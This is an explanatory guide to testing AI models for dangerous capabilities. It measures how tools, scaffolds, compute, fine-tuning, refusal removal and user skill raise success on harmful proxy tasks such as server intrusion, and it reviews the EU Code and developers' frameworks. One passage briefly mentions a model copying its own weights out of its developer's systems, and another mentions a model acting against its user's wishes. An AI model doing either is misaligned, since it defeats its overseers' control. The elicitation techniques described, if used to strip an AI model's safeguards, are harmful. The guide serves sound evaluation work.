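# Testing what makes an AI system more dangerous: tools, scaffolding, compute, fine-tuning and user skill

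## What enabling and amplifying conditions are

An enabling condition is something added to an AI system, or to the person using it, that raises success on a harmful task from below a stated threshold to at or above it. An amplifying condition raises success that had already reached the threshold. Tools, extra computing time, further training and the user's own expertise can each be either kind of condition. The terms are used in testing AI models for dangerous capabilities, which AI companies and government institutes do around a model's release. Each test measures a model in one set-up, with a particular prompt, particular tools or none, a time limit, and safeguards on or off. People who use the model afterwards choose their own set-up, which may well be stronger than the one tested.

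### One model in different set-ups

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a language model can break into a company's server. She cannot try this on a real company, so she builds a practice server with a known flaw on a closed network. Breaking into it is a proxy task, meaning a harmless or less harmful task that needs the same skills as the harmful one. She runs 100 attempts in each of five set-ups. All the figures are invented.

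| Set-up | Successes in 100 attempts (invented) |
|---|---|
| Released model, short prompt, no tools, 10,000 tokens, safeguards on | 4 |
| The same, with 100,000 tokens | 6 |
| The same as the top row, with a command line and a scaffold | 24 |
| The same as the top row, but a version that does not refuse | 10 |
| The same as the top row, after fine-tuning on network security | 12 |

The top three rows use the same model and differ only in the setup around it. An evaluator who tested only the setup in the top row would report a success rate of 4%, while one who tried the command line would report 24%.

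The top row is the baseline system, against which she measures everything else. She has to state it in full: model version, prompt, tools, budget and safeguards. A condition is anything she adds to or changes about the baseline or its user. Each of the other rows adds one condition, counting the command line and its scaffold as one.

A language model handles text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. The token budget is the amount of text the model may read and write in one attempt. A command line lets the model type instructions to a computer. In the top row, the model can only write a script, which the evaluator runs once. The scaffold, or harness, is the program around the model that lets it plan, call tools, keep notes and act over many steps. Here it passes each instruction to the computer and returns the result to the model, until the attempt succeeds or the budget runs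 out.

The conditions in the last two rows change the model itself. Developers train their models to refuse many harmful requests, meaning that the model declines to do what the user wants. For testing, they often keep a helpful-only model, a version trained or altered so that it does not refuse. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, which changes its weights, the numbers that make up the model. Malicious fine-tuning is fine-tuning that an evaluator does to imitate a hostile actor who has obtained the weights.

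Uplift is the gain over a control that lacks the condition, so the command line and scaffold give an uplift of 20 percentage points. Researchers also use the word for how much more someone achieves with an AI system than someone working without it. Marginal risk, a related idea, is the risk that a system adds beyond what existing tools and models allow.

Elicitation is a deliberate effort to get the best performance a model can give on a task. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary 2025 code of practice for companies that build the most advanced models, describes it as technical work to enhance a model's capabilities, among other things, so that evaluators can measure the full range likely to be attainable. Under-elicitation occurs when a test result falls below what the model could do with effort that a relevant actor could make. The 4% in the top row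 is an example if the evaluator is worried about a competent criminal with a computer.

### Capability, propensity and affordance

A capability is something a model can do, a propensity is something it tends to do, and an affordance is something its surroundings let it do. Apollo Research, a London organisation that evaluates AI systems, defined capability in almost these words in comments to the US standards institute NIST, and defined propensity as how likely a model is to show a capability across different settings. The term "affordance" comes from a paper by some of Apollo's staff, *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2024), which uses it for the resources and opportunities an AI system has for affecting the world, such as an internet connection.

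They then divide capability by how much it depends on those resources. Absolute capabilities are everything a system could do given any affordances. Contextual capabilities are what it could do with the affordances it has now. For a system that knows how to browse the web but has no connection, browsing is an absolute capability but not a contextual one. Reachable capabilities lie between the two and include whatever the system could do after obtaining further affordances for itself. By these definitions, the command line in the invented case enlarged the model's contextual capabilities without changing its absolute ones.

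Refusal counts as a propensity. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, which usually declined to write harmful content but produced it once users got around its training. Test scores reflect both capability and propensity. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) tested this with four propensities, including risk aversion and the habit of giving opinions on subjects one knows nothing about. Among systems with similar capabilities, differences in propensity led to predictable differences in task performance. None of the four propensities was refusal to do harm, so the result supports the claim that propensities affect scores more than it supports the claim that refusal does.

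The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) give a more exact account of capability in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* On their account, a model can do something if and only if it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried". A refusal is therefore poor evidence of incapacity, because the model did not "try". They also distinguish what a model can do from what a user can do with it. A model that cannot create malware might still let inexperienced programmers create some, so user skill belongs among the enabling and amplifying conditions.

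Researchers disagree about where the model ends. Harding and Sharadin identify it with its architecture and weights, and treat prompts, content filters and programs that run its code as background conditions. Sharkey and colleagues use a larger unit, the AI system, which includes the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's first message, the prompts used in scaffolding, and databases from which the system retrieves documents. A new scaffold therefore changes capability on Sharkey and colleagues' account but not on Harding and Sharadin's. Sharkey and colleagues also list scaffolding among the things that determine affordances, so it falls on both sides of the line they draw. Probably no fact about the world settles where the model ends, but an evaluator doesn't need an answer as long as she records what belongs to the baseline and what she added.

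### The formal definition

Let p0 be the success rate of the baseline system on the task, p(c) the rate under condition c, and T a threshold that the evaluator states in advance.

- The condition is enabling if p0 < T ≤ p(c).
- The condition is amplifying if T ≤ p0 < p(c).

The threshold, T, should come from a threat model, a description of who might cause which harm, and with what skill, access, money and time. An attacker who can retry many times needs a lower success rate per attempt than one who gets a single chance before the defenders notice. Reasonable people will set T differently, and this can change whether a condition is labelled enabling or amplifying.

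| Threshold T | Ten times the tokens (4% to 6%) | Command line and scaffold (4% to 24%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | amplifying | amplifying |
| 5% | enabling | enabling |
| 20% | neither | enabling |
| 30% | neither | neither |

Nothing about the model, the tools or the attempts differs from row to row.

The choice of baseline can also change the label. Suppose the evaluator starts from the model with its command line and scaffold, at 24%, and then raises the token budget tenfold, which lifts success to 32% (also an invented figure). The larger budget is amplifying with T at 20% and enabling with T at 30%, although the same change from the bare baseline got no label at either threshold. It helps more here because the model can use the extra tokens to try again at the command line, whereas a model without tools has little use for them.

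So a report has to give both T and the baseline. A company that used the tool-equipped system as its baseline, with T at 20%, could truthfully report that it had found no enabling conditions, but only because the baseline had already passed the threshold. The comparison also needs one fixed version of the model. In the European Commission's glossary, "model" normally covers many versions with different fine-tuning, tools and safeguards, but it means a single version where the text compares models.

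With T at 20%, fine-tuning (4% to 12%) and the helpful-only version (4% to 10%) raise the success rate but are neither enabling nor amplifying under this definition. Dropping them would still be a mistake, because several such conditions together may cross a threshold that none crosses alone. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider* (2026) criticises many existing evaluations for assessing the parts of a system independently and giving less thought to how the parts reinforce or counteract each other. The labels also apply to true success rates, which a finite number of attempts can only estimate. An observed 24 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate from about 17% to 33%, so at T = 20% the "enabling" label in the table is provisional.

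### Three ways a condition can work

Different conditions can raise a score by the same amount for different reasons. One may remove a refusal, another may add an ability the model lacked, and a third may let the model use an ability it already had.

Removed refusals are the easiest to detect, because the evaluator can count them. If r is the share of attempts that the model refuses and s is its success rate on the rest, the overall rate is (1 − r) × s. Suppose the released model refused 60 of its 100 baseline attempts and succeeded in 4 of the other 40, so s is 10% and the overall rate is 4%. The helpful-only version refused nothing and succeeded in 10 of 100, so s is again 10%. It tried more often but was no better at breaking into servers. Suppose also that the fine-tuned version's extra training removed the refusals. If the refused attempts would have gone about as well as the others,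 6 of the 8 points it gained in reaching 12% come from lost refusals and only 2 from greater skill. The European Commission's code calls for companies to give their evaluation teams enough engineering support to find refusals of this kind, which can make a model look less capable than it is.

Added ability is harder to establish. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes two possible effects of post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text. Post-training may mainly make behaviours the model could already produce more likely, or it may expand the set of behaviours the model can produce. The type of training does not show which has happened. Good enough worked examples can teach a model behaviours it would not have produced by itself, while training by reward may only strengthen existing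 behaviours if it keeps the model close to its starting point. A model can also gain ability without any change to its weights. Sharkey and colleagues describe a model with no skill at cyber attacks that might show some once its instructions include the documentation for attack software.

Tools and access typically supply a system with means it lacked. According to *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a system's capabilities have some absolute limit, and its affordances partly determine how close it gets to that limit in a given context. In the invented case, refusals stayed at 60 in 100 when the model was given a command line, but success on the remaining 40 attempts rose from 10% to 60%. This suggests that the model already knew a good deal about breaking into servers but had lacked a way to test its guesses.

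Means and ability are hard to separate, though. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a model that cannot add two six-digit numbers but can find a calculator on the web, so it gets the right answer without having learned any arithmetic. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) would call this an extrinsic capability, which an AI acquires through external tools, as opposed to an inherent capability, which is part of the AI itself.

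A practical test is to remove the condition and see what remains. Skill added by fine-tuning stays in the weights and is present in every copy, whereas the calculator helps only while the model is connected to it. This difference affects the remedy. *The Loss of Control Playbook* recommends checking whether the intended task needs each affordance, and narrowing the permissions of those it does need. That advice suits a developer who controls the model's surroundings, but it does little against a person who runs a copy on their own computer and can connect any tools they like.

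### The nearest established terms

"Enabling condition" and "amplifying condition" are working terms, not standard ones. They partly overlap with elicitation and affordance, both explained above. A related term is "post-training enhancement", which Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, uses for techniques that improve a model's performance after its initial training, whether they change its weights or the way people use it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies' safety policies partly on how they allow for such enhancements, and warns that these scale much further in reasoning models, which can often do more when given more computing power at the time of use. Researchers sometimes express the size of an enhancement as a compute-equivalent gain, the extra training compute that would have produced the same improvement. None of these terms sets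 a threshold, and a user's expertise doesn't fit neatly under any of them.

Uplift can take the user into account. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, measure it as the performance of people with the AI divided by that of people without it. This requires trials with human participants. People in their control condition have ordinary tools such as a search engine, whereas the formal definition above allows any stated baseline. Readers also need the underlying success rates, because a ratio can rank conditions differently from a threshold. With T at 20%, a condition that raises success from 1% to 5% has a ratio of 5 but gets no label. One that raises it from 60% to 90% has a ratio of only 1.5 but is amplifying.

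When people without the AI never succeed and people with it sometimes do, the ratio becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a "novel-capability flag" that calls for the highest level of scrutiny. It is the closest existing idea to an enabling condition, with the threshold just above zero. That threshold is awkward because small trials can easily produce zero successes by chance. If none of 30 unaided participants succeeds, the true success rate could still be close to 10%.

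## Choosing which conditions to test

An evaluator could test a model under any number of conditions but has time for only a few. The threat model narrows the choice because it specifies each actor's access, skill, money and time. A condition is worth testing if an actor in the threat model could supply it and it might change how far that actor gets.

### From the actor to the conditions

The first condition to choose is the user's level of access to the model, because it limits all the others. Someone using a chat product can send messages to the model and use the tools the developer has built in. A programming interface lets a customer's own software send requests to the model, so the customer can build a scaffold around the model. Some developers also sell a fine-tuning service, which trains a private copy of the model on the customer's examples while the weights stay on the developer's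 computers. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model on their own machines, retrain it as they like and leave out the developer's filters.

Skill, money and time determine how much of that access the actor can use. The table below shows this for an attack on the company server in the earlier example.

The criminal group is based on the definition of "non-state external threats" in the final *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Union's code of practice. The chapter describes roughly ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation, with attack infrastructure but no prior access to the target. This definition was written for protecting weights from theft, so applying it to misuse is a stretch, but it is at least published. The novice's skill follows OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which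 defines a novice in the context of biological and chemical threats as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. The other figures are invented.

| | Novice with a chat product | Skilled criminal group | State-backed team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Chat product | Programming interface and fine-tuning service | Stolen or openly released weights |
| Skill | Basic technical background | Ten experienced security professionals | Fifty specialists, including machine-learning engineers |
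| Money | €100 | €1 million | €50 million |
| Time | Two weeks | Six months | Two years |
| **Conditions each could supply** | | | |
| Tools and scaffold | Whatever the product includes | Own scaffold, command line, commercial attack software | Custom scaffold, private tools, a replica of the target |
| Tokens | Up to the subscription's limit | As many as the group can buy | As many as its own computers can process |
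| Fewer refusals | Rewording of requests | Months of organised attempts | Retraining |
| Fine-tuning | None | On data that the provider accepts | Unrestricted |
| Expertise | Little ability to spot the model's mistakes | Can correct the model and take over where it fails | The same, across more fields |

The evaluator then has to turn each entry into a reproducible setting. Suppose the criminal group spends €200,000 of its million on the model and pays €10 per million tokens (these figures are also invented). That buys 20 billion tokens, enough for 2,000 attempts at 10 million tokens each. At the same price, the novice's €100 buys one such attempt. The baseline in the earlier example allowed only 10,000 tokens per attempt, a thousandth as many.

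Choosing conditions by actor also reduces the number of set-ups to test. Five conditions, each present or absent, give 32 combinations, which the table reduces to three bundles. The evaluator will need some further set-ups to find out which condition in a bundle makes the system more dangerous, but she can skip combinations that nobody in the threat model could put together, such as unrestricted fine-tuning on a novice's budget.

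If three bundles are still too many, she can look at where each actor gets stuck. An intruder has to find a flaw, write a working attack, move through the network and take the data unnoticed. Ten security professionals can do most of this by hand, so they probably lack labour most, and a scaffold with a large token budget would help them more than a model fine-tuned on knowledge they already have. A novice may never find the flaw. Companies rarely publish this kind of breakdown. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found one example among twelve companies, xAI's five-step account of biological or chemical weapon design.

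Conditions also spread between columns. Skilled people publish scaffolds, and criminals sell software to less skilled criminals, so a novice may gain a condition without gaining skill. An evaluator who wrote the novice's column a year ago should therefore check it again. Few companies promise to do so. In the same assessment, ten of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for monitoring changes outside the model, such as attackers' abilities and the falling cost of elicitation. Meta scored 25% for acknowledging that money may become less of a barrier to misuse.

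The actor may be the AI model itself. The Code's glossary counts AI models among possible insider threats, including a model that copies its own weights out of the developer's systems. In that scenario, the evaluator asks which systems the model can reach, how much computing power it can use and how long it runs before a person checks on it. The answers change over the model's life. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment, with models confined to sandboxes (closed computing environments) during research. A model may have more tools and fewer barriers once staff begin to use it for their work, so evaluators would need to test more conditions for internal deployment than for research.

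### What the EU Code requires

Companies can follow the Code to comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), they may also show compliance in other ways. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's enforcement powers followed a year later.

A company that signs the Code must assess at least four risks from its most advanced models: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. It must write scenarios for each risk and consider the risk's possible sources, which an appendix lists under capabilities, propensities, and "model affordances and other systemic risk sources". The thirteen items under the last heading are the closest the Code comes to a list of conditions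 to test, but an evaluator can switch only some of them on and off. The grouping below is not the Code's own.

| Use in choosing conditions | Items on the Code's list |
|---|---|
| The evaluator can vary these in a test | Access to tools, computing power or physical systems; scalability, for example through parallel copies; level of human oversight; vulnerability to removal of guardrails; interactions with other AI systems |
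| These affect who can misuse the model and with what access | Release and distribution strategy; vulnerability to theft or leaks; weak infrastructure security; number of users; balance between offence and defence, including the number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors |
| These affect how much harm follows or how well people can foresee it | Vulnerability of the affected environment; lack of explainability or transparency; inappropriate use, such as use for tasks beyond the model's abilities |

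The appendix lists the ability to use tools as a capability and access to tools as an affordance, so a test without tools examines neither. The list is explicitly open-ended, and it includes user expertise only indirectly, through the capacity of malicious actors.

The duty to choose realistic conditions is in another appendix, on elicitation. Signatories must use techniques that minimise the risk of under-elicitation, "such as by adapting test-time compute, rate limits, scaffolding, and tools", and by fine-tuning and prompt engineering. (Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses while it works on a task.) At a minimum, they must do two things:

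- "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario"
- match the way they expect people to use the model, for example by testing it with an equivalent scaffold or equivalent access to tools

To determine expected use, a company has to look at the products it is planning or considering for the model. It also has to look at known uses of similar models, unless it can rule out similar use of its own model. So a company that intends to sell only a chat product would still have to test the model with a command line if customers already connect comparable models to one and could do the same with this model.

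The Code gives a team size, a budget and a time span for attackers who try to steal the weights, but not for the misuse actors whose elicitation the company must match. The company writes the misuse scenario, so it also chooses the actor. A company that wrote only about novices could match their elicitation with little effort. It would have to argue that novices were the only relevant actors, which would be hard to defend for cyber attacks, but the Code leaves the company and whoever reviews the argument to decide whether it holds.

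Other provisions make the list harder to neglect. Signatories must run lighter evaluations at trigger points throughout a model's life, and they may define those points by user access, computing power at the time of use or affordances. The report they submit before release must also state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which their case for accepting the risk would no longer hold. A company that had tested without fine-tuning would presumably have to consider naming a fine-tuning service as one of those conditions.

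### What developers' own frameworks promise

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out the duty to match attackers more fully than the Code does. It says evaluations should "approximate the full capability that the adversary contemplated by our threat model could extract". This involves testing with the most capable system settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses the test questions on safety grounds, and the best scaffolds available at the time. Testers should also adjust their effort to the access they expect attackers to have, for example by fine-tuning the model if OpenAI plans to release its weights.

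That example leaves out the table's state-backed team, which steals the weights. On a strict reading, the team would still count if OpenAI's threat model included it. On a looser reading, OpenAI could leave theft to its security staff and test only the access it meant to grant. Both readings are reasonable, but they lead to different lists of conditions to test.

Some of OpenAI's capability thresholds already specify actors and conditions. The "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons concerns meaningful help to novices, compared with the tools available in 2021. A model can reach the higher "Critical" threshold by helping an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or by completing the whole process without human intervention once someone connects it to tools and equipment. In September 2026 OpenAI concluded that its model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.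 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains this as an ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". Testing Astra without tools could not have shown whether it had this ability, however good the prompts were.

The framework also identifies changes that call for a new assessment, including a new fine-tuning option, the release of weights and significant new features. This is useful to evaluators because each new form of access a developer opens adds a set of conditions to test for at least one actor in the table.

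*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published by SaferAI in December 2025, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria. One criterion was how well each company justified that its elicitation methods were comprehensive. OpenAI scored highest, at 90%. Anthropic and Microsoft each got 75%, because they acknowledged the need to match realistic attackers and listed some methods, "but without quantitative specifics". Five companies scored zero. A related criterion was whether companies explain how post-training enhancements affect their capability assessments. The top score was 50%, which Microsoft and one other company received, and seven companies scored 10% or less. Microsoft commits to retesting models at least every six months to account for progress in fine-tuning and tools.

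These grades cover only written commitments. A company might elicit thoroughly and write little about it, or the reverse, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* acknowledges both this limit and the subjective judgment in its scoring. But even OpenAI's passage on elicitation, which was graded highest, gives no budget, number of attempts or size for the adversary's team. An outsider checking whether OpenAI had matched its adversary would have nothing to compare the test with.

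OpenAI has published one new framework since then and is rewriting another. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, sets out how the company meets the EU Code and a Californian law on advanced AI. It keeps the older document's caution that OpenAI treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use. It adds that OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because the company could not rule that out. The chapter on risk assessment has no counterpart to the sentence about the adversary. OpenAI probably hasn't retreated from that position, since OpenAI (2026) said when announcing the new framework that the older one "remains the foundation" of its approach.

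The older wording may not last, though. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was revising the *Preparedness Framework* after Astra came close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI still linked to the 2025 version when it classified Astra two weeks later.

### What an outside evaluator can test

An evaluator who works for the developer can, in principle, use any version of the model, but an outsider can test only the conditions that her access allows. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) describe three levels of access in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. With black-box access, evaluators send the model requests and read its answers. Grey-box access also gives them a limited view of the model's internal workings and lets them fine-tune it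 on their own data. White-box access gives them a full view of those workings and lets them change them. The table matches these levels with the three actors. Its last column is inferred from the paper's taxonomy, which does not include it.

| Access | Conditions the evaluator can add | Actor she can imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Public product only, after release | Better prompts, plus a scaffold if there is a programming interface; safeguards stay on | Novice |
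| Black-box, before release | A helpful-only version, and filters switched off, if the developer provides these options | Criminal group, apart from its fine-tuning |
| Grey-box | Fine-tuning on her own data; different methods of choosing the model's next token | Criminal group, and part of what a state-backed team could do |
| White-box | Fine-tuning towards a goal she defines; direct changes to the model's internal states | State-backed team, within her budget |

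Helpful-only versions fall under black-box access, so a developer can let outsiders test without refusals and without exposing the model's weights or internals. Fine-tuning is the main condition that black-box evaluators have to leave out. Charnock and colleagues consider fine-tuning especially valuable for testing models that users will be able to modify, either because the weights are public or the developer sells fine-tuning.

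Evaluators may have the access they need to test a condition but not enough time. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. They argue that with three weeks or less, evaluators usually cannot build a custom scaffold or repeat tests that failed. A team that is allowed to test a better scaffold might therefore be unable to build one in time. Its results would then partly reflect the short schedule, though they would appear to reflect only the model.

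To copy the set-up that customers will get, an evaluator testing expected use also needs to know how the developer's own scaffold works. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, and only the highest, AL3, includes the scaffold's design, along with white-box access. An evaluator at the lowest level, AL1, would learn the model's standing instructions and which tools it has, but would have to guess how the product combines them. This is a problem because the Code calls for outside evaluations that match expected use, and Charnock and colleagues regard AL1 as the minimum that the Code requires. A developer could avoid the problem by letting outsiders run tests through its scaffold without showing them the source code.

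Developers have reason to limit evaluators' access, since evaluators with deeper access could leak trade secrets or ways around safeguards. A dishonest evaluator could also use a helpful-only model to plan an attack. Charnock and colleagues think that companies can manage most of these risks with controlled interfaces, confidentiality agreements and similar measures. They judge that AL2 access, which includes fine-tuning, is clearly feasible today. White-box access has been tried less, and as of January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluators who had piloted it on a model with secret weights.

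An outside evaluator should publish a list of both the conditions she tested and those she could not. If she had no permission to fine-tune, the entry for fine-tuning should read "not tested". If the entry is missing, readers may assume that fine-tuning made no difference.

### The worst case and expected use

An evaluator who cannot test every set-up on her list could concentrate on the worst case, which is the strongest set-up that any actor in the threat model could assemble, or on expected use, which covers the set-ups that ordinary customers will have.

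A low score in one expensive worst-case test can make many cheaper tests unnecessary. Suppose the threshold is a 20% success rate, and a fine-tuned model that never refuses, with a good scaffold and a large token budget, succeeds in 8% of a large number of attempts. Weaker set-ups will probably fall below the threshold too. The worst case also matters because safeguards fail. A score that depends on refusals holds only until someone finds a way past them, and Charnock and colleagues warn that developers who report results only with safeguards on can make a system look less dangerous than it would be without them. The argument for worst-case testing is strongest for models with public weights, because a developer cannot recall them after a mistake.

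The inference from strong set-ups to weak ones can fail because conditions can interfere with each other. For example, fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples might make a model worse at working with its scaffold. The worst case is the combination with the highest score, which may not be the one with the most conditions, so the evaluator may have to try several combinations to find it.

A high score in the worst case is less useful by itself. If the state-backed team's set-up reaches 70%, the evaluator knows that this team could cross the threshold but not whether others could. If she then finds 35% for the criminal group and 6% for the novice, the developer has reason to guard the weights and restrict the programming interface, while the chat product may be acceptable as it is. If she had tested only the state-backed team's set-up, the developer might have restricted all three, or dismissed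 the 70% as unrealistic and restricted none.

Testing only for the strongest actor also misses the harm that many weaker actors can do together. Suppose 5,000 malicious novices make one attempt each against less protected servers and succeed 1% of the time. They will break into about 50. One state-backed team that makes ten attempts with a 70% success rate will break into about seven. Those seven may well matter more if they include a hospital or a power grid, but a worst-case test would miss the 50. When each harm is modest and easy to repeat, more of the testing budget should go to the conditions of ordinary use.

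Expected use can be the more powerful set-up. A business may give a model standing access to its email, code and payment systems, which an outside attacker could not offer. If the concern is an accident, or a model that acts against its user's wishes, this ordinary deployment may be the worst case, and an evaluator who considered only criminals and spies would miss it.

Signatories of the EU Code have to match their tests to both misuse actors and expected use, so they mostly have to decide what to test first and how much effort to give each test. Starting with the worst case seems sensible when the main fear is deliberate misuse by a capable actor. If the score stays well below the threshold, the evaluator can test the weaker actors only lightly. If it crosses the threshold, she works down the table to find the weakest actor who also crosses it. Planned products with unusual access to tools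 or data need their own test whatever the worst-case score, because the attackers' bundles may not include that access.

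## Designing the comparison and measuring the effect

Once the evaluator has chosen the conditions, she has to measure how much each one changes the success rate, alone and in combination. Suppose the conditions are tools (a command line with its scaffold) and fine-tuning on network security. She gives the model one attempt at each of 300 proxy tasks in each of four set-ups, or arms. The figures are invented, and the model is not the one in the earlier example.

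| Arm | Tasks solved out of 300 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 12 | 4% |
| Tools | 30 | 10% |
| Fine-tuning | 24 | 8% |
| Tools and fine-tuning | 90 | 30% |

### Why the comparison needs four arms

Without the combined arm, she would have seen two modest gains and might have guessed that the conditions together would reach about 14%. If she had run only the baseline and the combined arm, she would have known that the combination was dangerous but not which part to restrict.

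Everything except the condition being tested has to stay the same across the arms, including the tasks and the scoring. If the tools arm also had a larger token budget, nobody could say how much of its 6-point gain came from the tools.

The prompt is harder to hold fixed. A prompt written for a model without tools doesn't mention the command line, so a model given that prompt may never use it and would then probably score about 4% again. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators, recommends identical scoring everywhere but allows prompts to differ when the aim is to find out what a model can do. The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. A reasonable compromise is to tune the prompt separately in each arm with the same effort, say 20 versions each. If the tools arm got two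 weeks of tuning and the baseline got an afternoon, part of the measured gain would come from the extra tuning.

Five conditions have 32 possible combinations, but a smaller plan tests only 12: the baseline, each condition added alone, the full bundle, and the full bundle with each condition removed in turn. Adding a condition to the baseline and removing it from the bundle can give very different estimates of its effect. In the example, adding tools to the baseline gains 6 points, while removing them from the bundle loses 22 and removing fine-tuning loses 20. These two losses sum to 42 points, although the bundle gained only 26, so there is no natural way to divide the gain between the two conditions.

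### Development tasks, test tasks and the pilot

An evaluator who tunes her prompts on the same tasks she reports will overstate the result. Suppose she tries 20 prompts on 100 tasks, and each prompt has a true success rate of 4%. If the prompts' results vary independently, the best one will score about 8% on average, by luck. That apparent gain of 4 percentage points is as large as the effect of fine-tuning in the example.

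She therefore needs separate tasks for development. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests a three-way split: two to five tasks for exploring by hand, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% kept unseen until the final run. It calls these percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute size of each set usually matters more. Following them strictly would require 1,000 to 1,500 tasks to leave 300 for the test, and few teams could build that many realistic break-ins. Sixty development tasks plus 300 test tasks might be enough.

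Tasks that rely on the same flaw should all go in either the fine-tuning set or the test set, and none of the test tasks should appear in the fine-tuning data. Otherwise the fine-tuning arm measures memorization. Test tasks can also end up in developers' training data, which is one reason to keep the tasks secret. SecureBio, which assesses models for biological risks, keeps a private set of tasks for this sort of purpose.

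Evaluators run a pilot on the development tasks before the full run, mainly to find faults in the set-up. If the command line fails to start in a third of attempts, a true success rate of 15% could be measured as 10%. A pilot is a poor way to estimate low success rates, though, because at a true rate of 4%, a pilot of 20 tasks has a 44% chance of producing no successes.

### Registering the analysis

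After the pilot and before the full run, the evaluator writes down what she will count as a result. Her plan should give the baseline, the arms, the comparisons she intends to make, the number of attempts, the threshold and its source, the measure of effect, and how she will handle attempts that crash.

The number of comparisons can change the conclusion. If fine-tuning had no effect, chance would still produce a gap as large as 4% against 8% in about 3.9% of such tests. That is below the usual 5% threshold, so it counts as evidence of an effect. But an evaluator who makes many comparisons will find some large gaps by chance, so statisticians lower the threshold as the number of comparisons grows. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, offers a common correction called Holm's procedure and applies it to every pair of models, not only the pairs a user might want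 to report. Fine-tuning passes Holm's procedure with three planned comparisons, each of the other arms against the baseline, but fails with all six possible pairs of arms. An evaluator who chose between three and six after seeing the data could therefore get whichever result she preferred.

Published procedures cover most of these steps. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2025, describes a checklist that AISI uses in its own work. Researchers following it must set a suitable baseline, choose a specific type of analysis, run a pilot and keep test data out of training. They must also fix gross failures in the set-up, try the prompting techniques that could plausibly help, and report negative results along with positive ones so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments. AISI treats the more intuitive parts of elicitation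 as evolving norms, which seems right, since no checklist can guarantee that someone will think of a good scaffold.

*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026) sets out a more general procedure in six phases. The right-hand column shows it applied to the four-arm test.

| Phase | Main work | In the four-arm test |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goals and objectives | State the purpose, the target and the criteria for success | Find out whether tools or fine-tuning bring the model to the threshold |
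| 2. Evaluation design | Choose methods and specify the analysis | Four arms, 300 tasks, difference in percentage points |
| 3. Project plan | Write the plan and pre-register it | Deposit a dated copy before the full run |
| 4. Data collection | Run pilots, then collect the full data | Repair the tools, then make 1,200 attempts |
| 5. Data analysis | Carry out the planned analysis and quantify uncertainty | Compare the arms, then look into anything odd |
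| 6. Conclusions and review | Report the findings and explain departures from the plan | Say, for example, why 12 crashed attempts were run again |

Pre-registration means depositing a time-stamped plan before collecting the data. The plan can stay private, which matters when it describes dangerous tasks. Evaluators can still depart from it if they say so. Carro and colleagues are mostly concerned about companies that publish only flattering benchmarks to make their systems look capable. In a test for dangerous capabilities, a company may want a low score. It could get one by dropping the strongest arm or moving the threshold after seeing the results, and a dated plan would reveal either change.

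There is still little evidence that these procedures improve AI evaluations. Carro and colleagues base their argument on medicine and other sciences, where pre-registration tends to reduce false positives. They demonstrate their protocol by recasting five existing studies in its format and applying it to one hypothetical case. These examples show that the protocol is flexible, but they don't test whether following it leads to more accurate results.

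### Difference, ratio and odds ratio

The evaluator can express the same gain in several ways. One is the odds ratio, which is based on odds (successes divided by failures). The baseline's odds are 12 to 288, or about 0.042.

| Measure | Calculation for tools | Tools | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 10% − 4% | 6 points | 4 points | 26 points |
| Ratio | 10% ÷ 4% | 2.5 | 2.0 | 7.5 |
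| Odds ratio | (30/270) ÷ (12/288) | 2.7 | 2.1 | 10.3 |

The difference between two success rates is the easiest measure to compare with a threshold, but it can hide a large change when both rates are low. Rises from 0.1% to 2.1% and from 50% to 52% are both 2 percentage points. For an attacker who needs one success and can make 50 independent attempts, the first rise lifts the chance of succeeding from about 5% to 65%. The second has almost no effect, because the attacker was already nearly certain to succeed.

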